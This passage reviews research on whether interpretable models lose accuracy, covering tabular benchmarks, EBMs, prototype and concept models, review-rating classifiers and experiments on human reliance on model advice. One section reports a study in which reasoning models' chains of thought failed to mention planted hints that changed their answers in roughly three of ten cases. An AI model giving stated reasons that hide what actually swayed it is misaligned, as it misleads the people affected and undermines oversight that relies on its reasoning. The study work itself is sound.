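A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. To make an artificial table, a program creates a random network of causes and effects, generates columns of data from it, and picks one column as the outcome. The model learns to predict the outcome in some rows from their other columns and from rows where the outcome is known. When a court later supplies its past cases and a new defendant's details, the model predicts the defendant's outcome in one pass, without further training.

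These models are opaque even by the standards of machine learning. The largest version described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) has 220 million parameters, none of them specific to the court's data. Each prediction depends on all the past cases at once. Cheng and colleagues cite an analysis by Biloš and others in which the final step of several such models was a fairly simple comparison of the new row with similar old ones. This step resembles a nearest-neighbor method, but the measure of similarity comes from earlier layers that nobody can follow.

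When Erickson and colleagues launched the TabArena benchmark in June 2025 with 16 models, boosted trees were still strong contenders. Neural networks had caught up with them given enough tuning, and foundation models excelled on the smaller datasets. One of the foundation models could use at most 10,000 training rows. By October 2026 the leaderboard had 99 entries, many of them versions of the same method, and foundation models with default settings filled the top ten places. Prior Labs says that TabPFN-3.5 handles a million rows.

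The table shows selected entries from October 2026. Kumo-Tabular is the leading foundation model, and LightGBM is a boosted-tree program. Each of the last four entries is a weighted blend of several tuned versions of the method. Regression here means predicting a quantity, such as a price.

| Entry | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 38 classification datasets | Elo, 13 regression datasets | Improvability, all datasets |
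|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

Elo is a rating system from chess. If two methods have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of contests that A wins is

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

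Erickson and colleagues give a random forest with default settings a rating of 1,000, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. Kumo-Tabular's 703-point lead over the EBM implies that it would win on 98% of datasets. LightGBM would beat the EBM on 71%, and the EBM would beat the tuned random forest on 61%. The random forest, Breiman's own method and the one he graded A-plus for prediction, now usually loses to a model whose curves anyone can plot, so opacity alone doesn't make a model more accurate.

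The ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about two thirds of classification datasets and nearly nine tenths of regression datasets. Most disputes about interpretability concern classification, such as whether a defendant will return to court or a borrower will repay. The regression ratings are also less certain, because they rest on only 13 datasets.

The EBM's score of 1,254 slightly overstates how well readable models perform, because it comes from a blend of several EBMs. Without blending, a tuned EBM scores 1,220 and one with default settings scores 1,191. Averaging the log-odds of several EBMs produces another EBM, whose curves are the averages of the original curves. Averaging their probabilities does not produce an EBM, so the resulting blend may not be readable.

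### Wins and margins

Elo counts wins and ignores their size. A model that beat the EBM by 0.001 AUROC on every dataset, the margin by which TabICL led it in the heart-attack study, would have an enormous Elo lead. An Elo lead therefore means that one method is more reliably ahead, but a hospital also needs to know how large the difference is.

Improvability takes the size of the gap into account. For each dataset it is the percentage by which a method's error would fall if the analyst switched to whichever method did best there:

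improvability = (error − lowest error)/error.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUROC. In the heart-attack study without the giveaway answers, the EBM's error was 0.1570 and the lowest error was 0.1560, so the EBM's improvability was 0.6%, compared with its average of 20.6% on TabArena.

Because this measure is relative, datasets on which every method is nearly perfect can dominate the average. Suppose the EBM has an AUROC of 0.800 on nine datasets where the best method has 0.808, and 0.9990 on a tenth where the best has 0.9998. Its improvability is 4% on the first nine and 80% on the tenth, which averages to 11.6%. The tenth dataset contributes most of that figure, although its gap in AUROC is only a tenth as large as the others. A bank that screens millions of payments for fraud may care a great deal about removing 80% of a tiny error. This situation doesn't arise in courts,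 because no bail score comes close to an AUROC of 0.999.

On the classification datasets, average improvability is 5.7% for Kumo-Tabular, 19.3% for LightGBM and 22.1% for the EBM. As a rough conversion, if these averages described a single dataset, replacing the EBM with LightGBM would remove about 3% of its error, and replacing it with Kumo-Tabular would remove about 17%. If the EBM had an AUROC of 0.85, LightGBM would have 0.855 and Kumo-Tabular 0.876. Averages of percentages don't strictly convert like this, and datasets on which models are nearly perfect probably inflate them, so the gaps on noisy problems are likely to be smaller. Boosted trees share most of the EBM's shortfall on TabArena. In 2024, when boosted trees were the usual comparison, a researcher could reasonably find that interpretable models lost almost no accuracy. The evidence for a loss is stronger now because the competing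 models have improved.

### Comparing interpretable models with each other

The EBM isn't always the most accurate interpretable model, so its shortfall can be larger than the accuracy lost by requiring interpretability. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, on 216 real datasets. In regression, the ranking was fairly stable, with EBMs and symbolic regression at the top. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. The researchers could predict which method would do better from simple properties of a dataset, such as how close to linear it is.

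In classification, they found no consistent ranking of the methods. The scores overlapped heavily, the most accurate method changed from one dataset to the next, and the properties that worked for regression gave no useful guidance. A hospital predicting a yes-or-no outcome therefore has to try several interpretable methods on its own data. Those that search for very sparse models take much longer to train.

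Their study includes no opaque model, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable one. But it affects how to read TabArena. If a different interpretable method performs best on each classification dataset, an analyst who tries all seven and keeps the one with the best validation score should do somewhat better than one who always uses an EBM. A leaderboard that compares one or two interpretable methods with dozens of opaque ones will therefore tend to overstate the loss in accuracy.

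### When new cases differ from old ones

TabArena splits each table at random into training and test cases, but organizations usually apply a model to next year's patients or to patients at a hospital that contributed no data. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, covers 142 datasets, including some whose test cases come from a later period or from a group missing from the training data. The BeyondArena leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues print has 41 entries, including linear models but no EBM.

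The ranking on BeyondArena is similar to that on TabArena, but the gaps are smaller. The Elo ratings imply that Kumo-Tabular would beat tuned LightGBM on 83% of BeyondArena datasets, compared with 96% on TabArena. Tuned linear models would lose to LightGBM on 80%, compared with 92%. Shifts between old and new cases may partly explain this, but BeyondArena also contains more very large tables and tables with text, so the overall results can't isolate the effect of those shifts. Prior Labs concede that tuned neural networks still lead their model on the grouped, temporal and large datasets. They add that many temporal datasets are also large, and that their model draws level when they exclude tables with more than 100,000 rows.

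Dimitriadis and colleagues tested their additive model CoGA2M, a GA2M with spline curves, under distribution shift. On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 ordinary datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in classification. For the shift test, they cut a connected region out of the middle of each dataset, trained on everything outside it and tested on the cases inside. A search algorithm moved the region to make those cases as hard to predict as possible.

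They compared CoGA2M with LightGBM on 22 regression datasets and measured how much each model's R², the share of the outcome's variation it explains, fell. CoGA2M lost less on 18 of the 22, with an average advantage of 0.25 across all the datasets. Two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury rates, account for more than 60% of the total advantage, and the median was 0.12. The result makes sense because CoGA2M's smooth curves can continue sensibly across a gap in the data, while LightGBM's trees have no cases there from which to choose their steps. EBMs also use trees, so they may not share this advantage. Real shifts also don't usually resemble a gap that an algorithm has chosen to be difficult. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their 2022 models unchanged to the 2023 survey, AUROC changed by no more than 0.002.

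### Whether people can read the winning models

Anyone can plot an EBM's curves, but Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the plots are often too irregular to interpret or to check against expert knowledge, especially the maps for pairs of inputs. The number of plots is also a problem. The default setting that Koike used allows five pair terms per input, so a table with 21 inputs can produce 21 curves and 105 maps. CoGA2M includes every possible pair, so 20 inputs produce 190 maps. Dimitriadis and colleagues also found that some of CoGA2M's curves had sharp features in regions where no data supported them.

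Koike's alternative, the bivariate additive model (BAM), has a fixed number of pair terms, each of which must be shaped like a single smooth hill or valley. A version that predicts survival on the Titanic has only three. For one passenger, the constant was −0.010 and the terms contributed 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, which gives about a 13% chance of survival. A reader can see that the second term accounts for almost the whole prediction and can check whether its map makes sense.

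Koike compared a 15-term BAM with other models on six datasets, five of which are in the table. The first two columns give root mean squared error, where lower is better, and the others give AUROC.

| Model | Bike rentals (error) | California house prices (error) | Income (AUROC) | Diabetes (AUROC) | Titanic (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.728 | 0.907 | 0.825 | 0.855 |
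| EBM without pairs | 99.8 | 0.550 | 0.928 | 0.829 | 0.857 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 | 0.462 | 0.929 | 0.831 | 0.865 |
| BAM | 66.0 | 0.589 | 0.912 | 0.824 | 0.869 |

Pair terms halve the EBM's error on bike rentals, presumably because demand at eight in the morning depends on whether it is a working day. On income and diabetes, they add at most 0.002 AUROC, so an analyst could drop all the pair-term maps and keep only the single-feature curves. The Titanic results vary too much between test splits to rank the models.

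Moving from the EBM with pairs to BAM lowers AUROC by 0.017 on income and 0.007 on diabetes, and raises the error on bike rentals by a third. Each of these losses is larger, on its own scale, than the EBM's loss relative to boosted trees in the heart-attack study. For some tasks, then, the largest loss of accuracy may come from moving from a model that people can plot to one that they can grasp. The true losses could be slightly larger than the table shows, because Koike trained BAM ten times on each split and kept the run that best fitted the training data, but ran the EBM once with its default settings.

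An organization might instead keep an opaque model and show people plots of how its average prediction changes with each input. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that if the inputs are statistically independent, adding up the plotted curves gives the best possible additive summary of the model. This summary leaves out exactly the effects of interactions between inputs. A person who reads only the plots is therefore no better informed than if the organization had used an additive model, while the opaque model still uses interactions that the person can't see. The result fails on real data, where inputs are correlated, and the plots may describe the model better or worse than the theory suggests.

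Readable structure has practical uses, but they can be easy to exaggerate. With the same cutoff for both sexes, the heart-attack EBM caught a larger share of past heart attacks among men than among women, by an average of 13 percentage points. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could see in the fitted model that sex interacted with age, general health and smoking. They removed those interaction terms and adjusted the constant for each sex, which reduced the gap to about 1 point. They achieved almost the same result with the opaque XGBoost model, without inspecting its structure, by setting separate cutoffs for men and women. The EBM let them see where the gap arose, but XGBoost was just as easy to correct once they had measured the gap.

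### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how well the inputs predict the outcome. Survey answers only weakly predict a person's medical history, and this kind of noise narrows the gaps between models. Bike rentals depend closely on the time of day and the calendar, and a model that misses the interaction between the two is much less accurate. Foundation models may be particularly weak on noisy data. Cheng and colleagues discard artificial tables with too little signal before training, and warn that this may make their model less reliable on real problems where the signal is weak.

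Interpretable models used to have an advantage on small tables because they had less estimation error. Pretraining removes this advantage, which was one of the arguments for simple models. A foundation model uses what it learned from other tables, so it can be flexible without having to estimate everything from the court's few cases. This may be why foundation models did best on small datasets first.

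However, an organization with little data will struggle to confirm the advantage. If a court holds out 250 past cases, 50 of which ended in a missed hearing, it can measure an AUROC of 0.75 only to within about 0.08. Testing both models on the same cases gives a more precise estimate of their difference, but usually not precise enough to detect a gain of 0.01. The court would have to rely on how the model performed on other organizations' data.

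With hundreds of thousands of rows, an organization can skip the ratings and compare the decisions each model would lead to. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose cutoffs meant to catch at least 85% of past heart attacks. The EBM and XGBoost both caught about 85% and correctly did not flag 68% of the people who had never had one.

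## Accuracy comparisons on images, text and language models

A single pixel of a photograph has no meaning on its own, unlike a column in a court's table. A brown pixel may belong to a sparrow, a branch or a shoe, and if the photographer moves the camera slightly, the sparrow's eye lands on different pixels. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) adds that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, whereas pixels and words depend on their order. "The court released the man" and "the man released the court" contain the same words but mean different things. A GAM with one curve per pixel would be easy to plot but nearly useless. An image network has to build its own features, such as edges, textures and eventually beaks, and people can't follow how it does so across many layers and millions of parameters.

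Rudin and colleagues deny that readable image models must be less accurate. They write that researchers have designed vision methods that "do not sacrifice accuracy but gain substantial interpretability", and they cite as examples prototype networks and concept bottleneck models, which both put a readable final stage on top of a network that nobody can read. For tables, they usually want a model whose whole calculation a person can follow, but for photographs they settle for a network that gives people a visual understanding of its intermediate steps.

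### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a prototype network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples. They tested it on a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The network works as follows:

1. An ordinary image network, the base network, divides the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid and describes each square with a list of numbers.
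2. The model stores ten prototypes per species. Each is the list of numbers for one patch of a training photograph, such as a woodpecker's head.
3. For each prototype, the model finds the square at the smallest distance d and computes a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. The score is high for a close match and near zero for a poor one.
4. The model multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

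In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity score of 6.5 with a stored image patch of a head, and its wing scored 4.4 with a stored patch of a wing. If each score had a weight of 1, the two would add 10.9 points to that species' total. A birdwatcher can look at both pairs of patches and judge whether they match.

Chen and colleagues tested six base networks with and without prototypes. Adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points and raised it for two of the six. The table gives three of their results, followed by newer ones from *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026), which kept the base network fixed and trained only the prototypes and the final stage. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

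| Task and base network | Accuracy without prototypes | Accuracy with prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| Birds, ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| Birds, ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| Birds, ConvNeXt-Tiny (2026) | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (2026) | 80.9% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Large (2026) | 84.1% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 (2026) | 80.7% | 80.1% |

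In Chen and colleagues' experiments, prototypes raised accuracy for the two weakest base networks and lowered it for the four stronger ones. In *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025), prototypes similarly raised accuracy by 0.7 and 2.3 points for the two weaker base networks and lowered it by 3.5 points for the strongest. Comparison with a mediocre opaque network can therefore hide a loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, prototypes increased the number of errors by between 3% and 16%. Still, ConvNeXt-Large with prototypes beat ResNet-50 without them, so the choice of base network can matter more than the prototypes.

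As with additive models, the most accurate version is not the easiest to read. When Janusz and colleagues let their network use every stored prototype for each bird species, its accuracy was 87.8%. Keeping only the ten most heavily weighted prototypes per species cut accuracy to 67.2%, and further training of the shortened model raised it to 86.1%.

### What a prototype matches

According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, the case for calling them interpretable rests on three conditions: the final stage must be simple, the prediction must depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes must reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two. The third depends on the base network, because two patches count as similar when that network gives them similar numbers, even if they look different to a person.

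Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that image patches a network scores as similar can look different to people, and vice versa. After they altered a photograph too slightly for people to notice, the network matched a stored image of a bird's head to the photographed bird's stomach, while still naming the species correctly. They also compressed the training photographs of only half the species, as a website might, to test a difference that could easily arise by accident. The similarity scores for those species then dropped sharply on uncompressed photographs that looked the same to a person. The network was using traces of the compression as evidence, but its explanation showed only matching patches of bird.

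In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the bird prototypes with patches from photographs of cars. One network still classified the species correctly 85.7% of the time, down from 87.2%. High accuracy is therefore little evidence that the pictures shown to the user explain the prediction.

Researchers also measure purity, which is how consistently a prototype corresponds to one body part that people have marked, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports a purity of 0.44 and an accuracy of 79.2% for Chen and colleagues' network, and a purity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 85.5% for a later one. A design called PIP-Net reached a purity of 0.92, but Janusz and colleagues measured only 0.35 when they gave it the usual coarse grid. Their own model scored 0.47.

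### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes its final prediction from named concepts that it predicts first. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied one to knee X-rays. An image network scores ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and a small second model predicts the severity of arthritis from those ten scores alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct its score, and the model recomputes the severity. People have to label the findings in the training images, but not in new ones.

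The X-ray model had an average error of 0.418 on a four-level severity scale, slightly better than an unrestricted network's 0.441. The same design was less accurate than an unrestricted network on the bird photographs, where it used 112 concepts such as wing color. It misidentified the species in 24% of photographs when the researchers trained the concept stage separately, compared with 17.5% for the unrestricted network. Training both stages together reduced the error to 19.9%.

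Radiologists use those same findings to grade arthritis, so the bottleneck loses little useful information there, whereas 112 attributes may not capture everything that separates 200 species. Joint training helps because it lets the model adjust its concept scores to improve the species prediction, which may also change what the scores mean.

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) compares concept models with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to a pretrained network's features. On the bird photographs, the probe was 84.4% accurate, and five concept models ranged from 57.1% to 82.0%. The best of the five on birds matched or beat the probe on four of eight datasets and was 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points less accurate on the others. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports a concept model that matched or exceeded its opaque teacher on all six datasets tested, without needing people to label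 concepts. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), accuracy rose with the number of concepts and nearly leveled off at 300, far more than a person would read for one prediction.

A concept model can sometimes match the opaque network's accuracy regardless of which concepts it uses. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that some concept models amount to a linear probe. If the steps from features to concepts and from concepts to the label are both weighted sums, they combine into a single weighted sum of the features. With enough concepts, the model can then be as accurate as the probe, whatever the concepts are called. The paper proposes putting a nonlinear step before the concept scores, so that the choice of concepts affects the prediction.

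### Where the accuracy of concept models comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigated this on the same bird photographs in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. Koh and colleagues had used majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, even when the relevant part of the bird was out of view. A model can therefore match every concept label by recognizing the species and reproducing that species' labels. These labels disagreed with what annotators recorded for the individual photograph in about 18% of cases.

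The researchers then trained classifiers on the annotators' concept labels alone, without the photographs. The best classifier identified 37.5% of species, while a standard concept bottleneck model working from the images reached 72.6%. Only one person had annotated each photograph, and yes-or-no labels omit differences of degree, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit on what the concepts alone can achieve. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the model's concept scores contain a good deal of information besides the named concepts.

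Much of the extra information came from other parts of the image. When Saralajew and colleagues computed each concept score from a small patch instead of the whole photograph, the accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time, mostly because the model used the head, which is a good clue to the species. Training on the labels for individual photographs raised that figure to 46%.

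They also tested a popular variant, the concept embedding model, by blurring the body part that a concept referred to. The concept's score fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. A person who corrects the score for "curved beak" in such a model may be changing a number that has little to do with the beak.

How much accuracy a concept model loses therefore depends on how strictly its concepts must match their names. The drop from 72% to 43% roughly indicates how large the loss can be, though using small patches also made the model worse at predicting the concepts themselves.

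### Predicting ratings from reviews

A readable model for text can give each word a weight. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) compared several models that predict a product's star rating from an Amazon review. The data were 10,000 reviews in each of four product categories, with equal numbers for each rating from one to five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The readable model in the table is a logistic regression on word counts, with rarer words weighted more heavily. BERT is a small language model, and the version used here was already trained to rate product reviews. The last column is a logistic regression that also receives BERT's score as an input.

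| Product category | Word weights | BERT | Word weights and BERT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and accessories | 48.1% | 53.8% | 53.7% |
| Office products | 53.8% | 55.8% | 59.0% |
| Automotive | 49.9% | 55.1% | 54.6% |
| Video games | 50.2% | 53.5% | 54.3% |

BERT's lead over word weights ranges from 2 to almost 6 points. Star ratings are noisy, since two customers might write much the same review but one gives three stars and the other four. This probably limits how much any model can outperform the others. The combined model beats BERT in two categories, but it isn't readable, because one of its inputs comes from BERT.

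The comparison may understate what language models can do, because BERT dates from 2018 and the researchers removed punctuation and common words that a language model could have used. But BERT also had an advantage, since it had already been trained on product reviews. The study covers only one task, in which a model can do fairly well by adding up positive and negative words. That method would not work for writing a legal summary or answering a medical question.

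### The reasons that language models state

No readable model comes close to a large language model's range of abilities, so there is no comparison that would show how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable one. Many recent language models do, however, write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this text can affect the answer, because the model uses it as input for the words that follow. But parts of the prompt can also affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

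*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models by planting hints that pointed to a particular answer. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the model's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate was 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash.

These rates depend partly on the scoring method. The main results use another language model, Sonnet, as the judge. A second method raised the rate for GPT-OSS-120B from 84.9% to 94.7% and lowered that for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0% to 71.9%. The test is also lenient in that a model passes by acknowledging the hint, even if the rest of its reasoning had nothing to do with the answer.

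Suppose a welfare office asks a language model to assess a claim, and the file contains an earlier official's recommendation to refuse it. If the average rate applied here, the claimant would receive reasons that didn't mention the recommendation in about three of every ten cases where it swayed the model. The researchers could detect such omissions because they had planted the hints themselves, but the claimant wouldn't know what to look for. People also give invented reasons for their choices, so this failure alone doesn't put language models below the human standard.

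### Explaining a decision from inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's output from its internal calculations instead of its stated reasons. Seet and colleagues describe a way to test such explanations that is stricter than asking whether they sound plausible. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain pattern of activity represents whether a claimant has children. She runs the model on two claims that differ in this respect, copies the pattern from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as her explanation predicts. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong.

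The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. One neuron therefore helps represent several unrelated things, and one concept is spread over many neurons. Researchers can often still find a direction in the network's activity that roughly corresponds to a concept, and adding to the activity along that direction can change the output predictably. Seet and colleagues point out that this lets people partly control a model without understanding it. Such methods can show that a particular factor influenced a decision, but they can't yet give a claimant a complete list of the factors and their weights, as a scorecard does for a defendant.

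### Where the claim of no trade-off holds

Rudin makes her claim chiefly about noisy problems, but noise doesn't seem to be enough, since word weights lost accuracy on review ratings, which are also noisy. The claim is safest for noisy problems whose inputs are already meaningful, as in most tables of data about people. For photographs, it roughly holds if people accept an opaque network with a readable final stage. The evidence is much weaker if they also require the prototypes or concepts to mean what they appear to mean.

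Readability matters more in some of these tasks than in others. Rudin and colleagues think it is probably unnecessary where people can check or correct the output afterwards, as when a model outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. A doctor can see whether the outline is right, but nobody can tell from a defendant's file whether he will miss a hearing.

A court that wants to use text can sometimes split the task between a language model and a scorecard. The language model could read a defendant's messages and record whether he confirmed his hearing date, and the scorecard could then add up the points. The defendant's lawyer could check that entry against the messages without understanding the language model. But the score would omit anything else in the messages that might have predicted his attendance.

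## Experiments on what people gain from a transparent model

A lawyer may check one line of a scorecard against a defendant's messages to contest a decision. A hospital's analysts may look for faults in the same kind of model before anyone uses it, and a judge may read it at a hearing to decide whether to follow it in that case. A model that serves one of these purposes may be little help with another. Most of the experiments test whether people rely on advice more sensibly, although the most famous argument for readable models is a story about finding a fault.

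### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a research project from the mid-1990s that tried several kinds of machine learning on the records of pneumonia patients. The project aimed to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced if-then rules that anyone could read. According to one rule, a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

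Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors considered asthma so dangerous in these cases that they usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The records therefore showed how asthmatics fared with intensive care, but the hospital needed to know how they would fare without it. Sending them home because a model rated them low-risk would have deprived them of the care that had reduced their risk.

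The researchers assumed the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew several ways to remove this pattern, such as dropping asthma from the inputs. They worried more about patterns nobody had noticed. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, a network might count pregnancy as protective. The project chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

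Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The GA2M beat logistic regression by 0.014 AUROC, compared with about 0.02 for the neural networks on the same data. Its plots showed the asthma effect again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had missed these last two effects, which may have the same cause as the asthma effect. An expert can delete or redraw such a curve.

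Testing the model on held-out patients would not have exposed the fault. The asthmatics among them had also received intensive care, so a model that classified them as low-risk would have scored well, and correcting it would have lowered its measured accuracy. None of the benchmark comparisons of interpretable and opaque models can detect this kind of mistake.

Still, we can't tell from one case how often reading a model finds a fault that testing misses. The readers were the researchers themselves, and the asthma rule was easy to doubt because most people know that asthma is bad for the lungs. The curve for chest pain is less obviously wrong, and Caruana and colleagues think it probably needs repair but would investigate it first. The project also didn't compare reading a model with other ways of finding faults. An analyst can switch the asthma entry in a patient's record on and off and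 see how an opaque model's prediction changes. She could do this for all 46 inputs in an afternoon, although she might miss an effect that appears only in combination with another input.

### Understanding what a model will do

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) measured how well people understood different models in two policy settings. In one, a model predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that schools could offer them tutoring. In the other, a model predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. The researchers recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate.

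Each person saw one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one random forest. Some forests came with explanations from SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each input moved a prediction. For each model, people predicted its output for one student or house, then named the input that mattered most to the model overall.

On average, people did no better on either task with the readable models, and they rated those models as more confusing. They did worst on the second task with the decision tree, because they often named the question at the top of the tree whether or not it mattered most. They were best at predicting the output of the random forest, without SHAP in the education setting and with SHAP in the housing setting.

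But the forest was only partly opaque, because everyone received an overview that included how important each input was to the model. People who saw the forest therefore already had the answer to the second task. Bell and colleagues also concede that some people misread that task as a question about the individual student or house. Each person did each task only once per model, with one of four profiles, so the results may depend on which profiles the researchers used.

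Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works. That seems right, and knowing what the model does may be enough for a teacher who wants to know roughly which students it will flag. It wouldn't have been enough to find the asthma rule, because a person who expects a model to be sensible will guess its output correctly except where it follows a strange rule.

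The study also doesn't show that people had to choose between accuracy and understanding. Tutors and inspectors could reach only a quarter of the students or houses, so the researchers measured what share of the top-ranked quarter were true cases. The opaque random forest tied with the better of the two readable models in both settings, at 70% for students and 78% for houses. XGBoost, another opaque model, reached 85% for houses, but no participant worked with it.

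### Following a model and catching its mistakes

Comparing a tree with a forest changes the model as well as its transparency. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) changed only what people saw. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 American online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. The formula had either two or eight inputs, and its coefficients were either shown along with its predictions or hidden. For ordinary apartments, the predictions were the same in every group.

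People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting its output, as the researchers had expected. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input formula as a black box. On ordinary apartments, following them more closely would have helped, because the formula alone was more accurate than people who adjusted its predictions. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst on these apartments.

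The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, which is far too much for a one-bedroom apartment. People who could see the formula corrected its price less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American ones.

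In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, it largely disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, but returned when there was no message. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suspect information overload, in which people who are busy reading coefficients pay less attention to the apartment. If so, a court could easily reduce the problem by having the judge form a view before seeing the score, or by flagging unusual cases.

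The researchers had designed the odd apartment by reading the coefficients and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. Seeing the coefficients helped them find where the model would fail, but it distracted the participants from the failure. The researchers were looking for a weak spot and could study the formula at leisure, while the participants had to enter a series of prices. This suggests that a readable model is more useful to people who audit it than to people who use it on one case after another, though online workers pricing apartments may be a poor guide to how a judge or doctor would behave.

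In the third experiment, the researchers also told one group that the black box's predictions came from a human expert. This group followed the advice about as closely as people who knew it came from a model.

### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

Many experiments add an explanation to a model's advice and measure whether the person and the model do better together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), although this figure may be inflated because studies that found such a gain were more likely to be published. The combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better in each experiment.

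Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered more. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments in which the AI was 73% accurate on every task. People alone identified 81% of birds correctly, and people with the AI identified 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and people with the AI 69%, still below the AI's 73%. This is likely because people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the advice. If a court adopts a score because it predicts better than judges, the judges may improve by using it and still do worse than the score alone.

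Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.3, but the uncertainty range was −0.18 to 0.48. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

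The idea is plausible, since people can't learn which explanations to trust if they never find out which predictions were right. This is a difficulty for courts, because a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have come back to court. The selective labels problem therefore limits what judges can learn as well as what researchers can measure.

### When an explanation persuades and when it informs

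Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that adding an explanation to an AI's answer made students more confident but not more accurate. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one picture is missing from a pattern. The students got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the answer, and 3.81 after the explanation.

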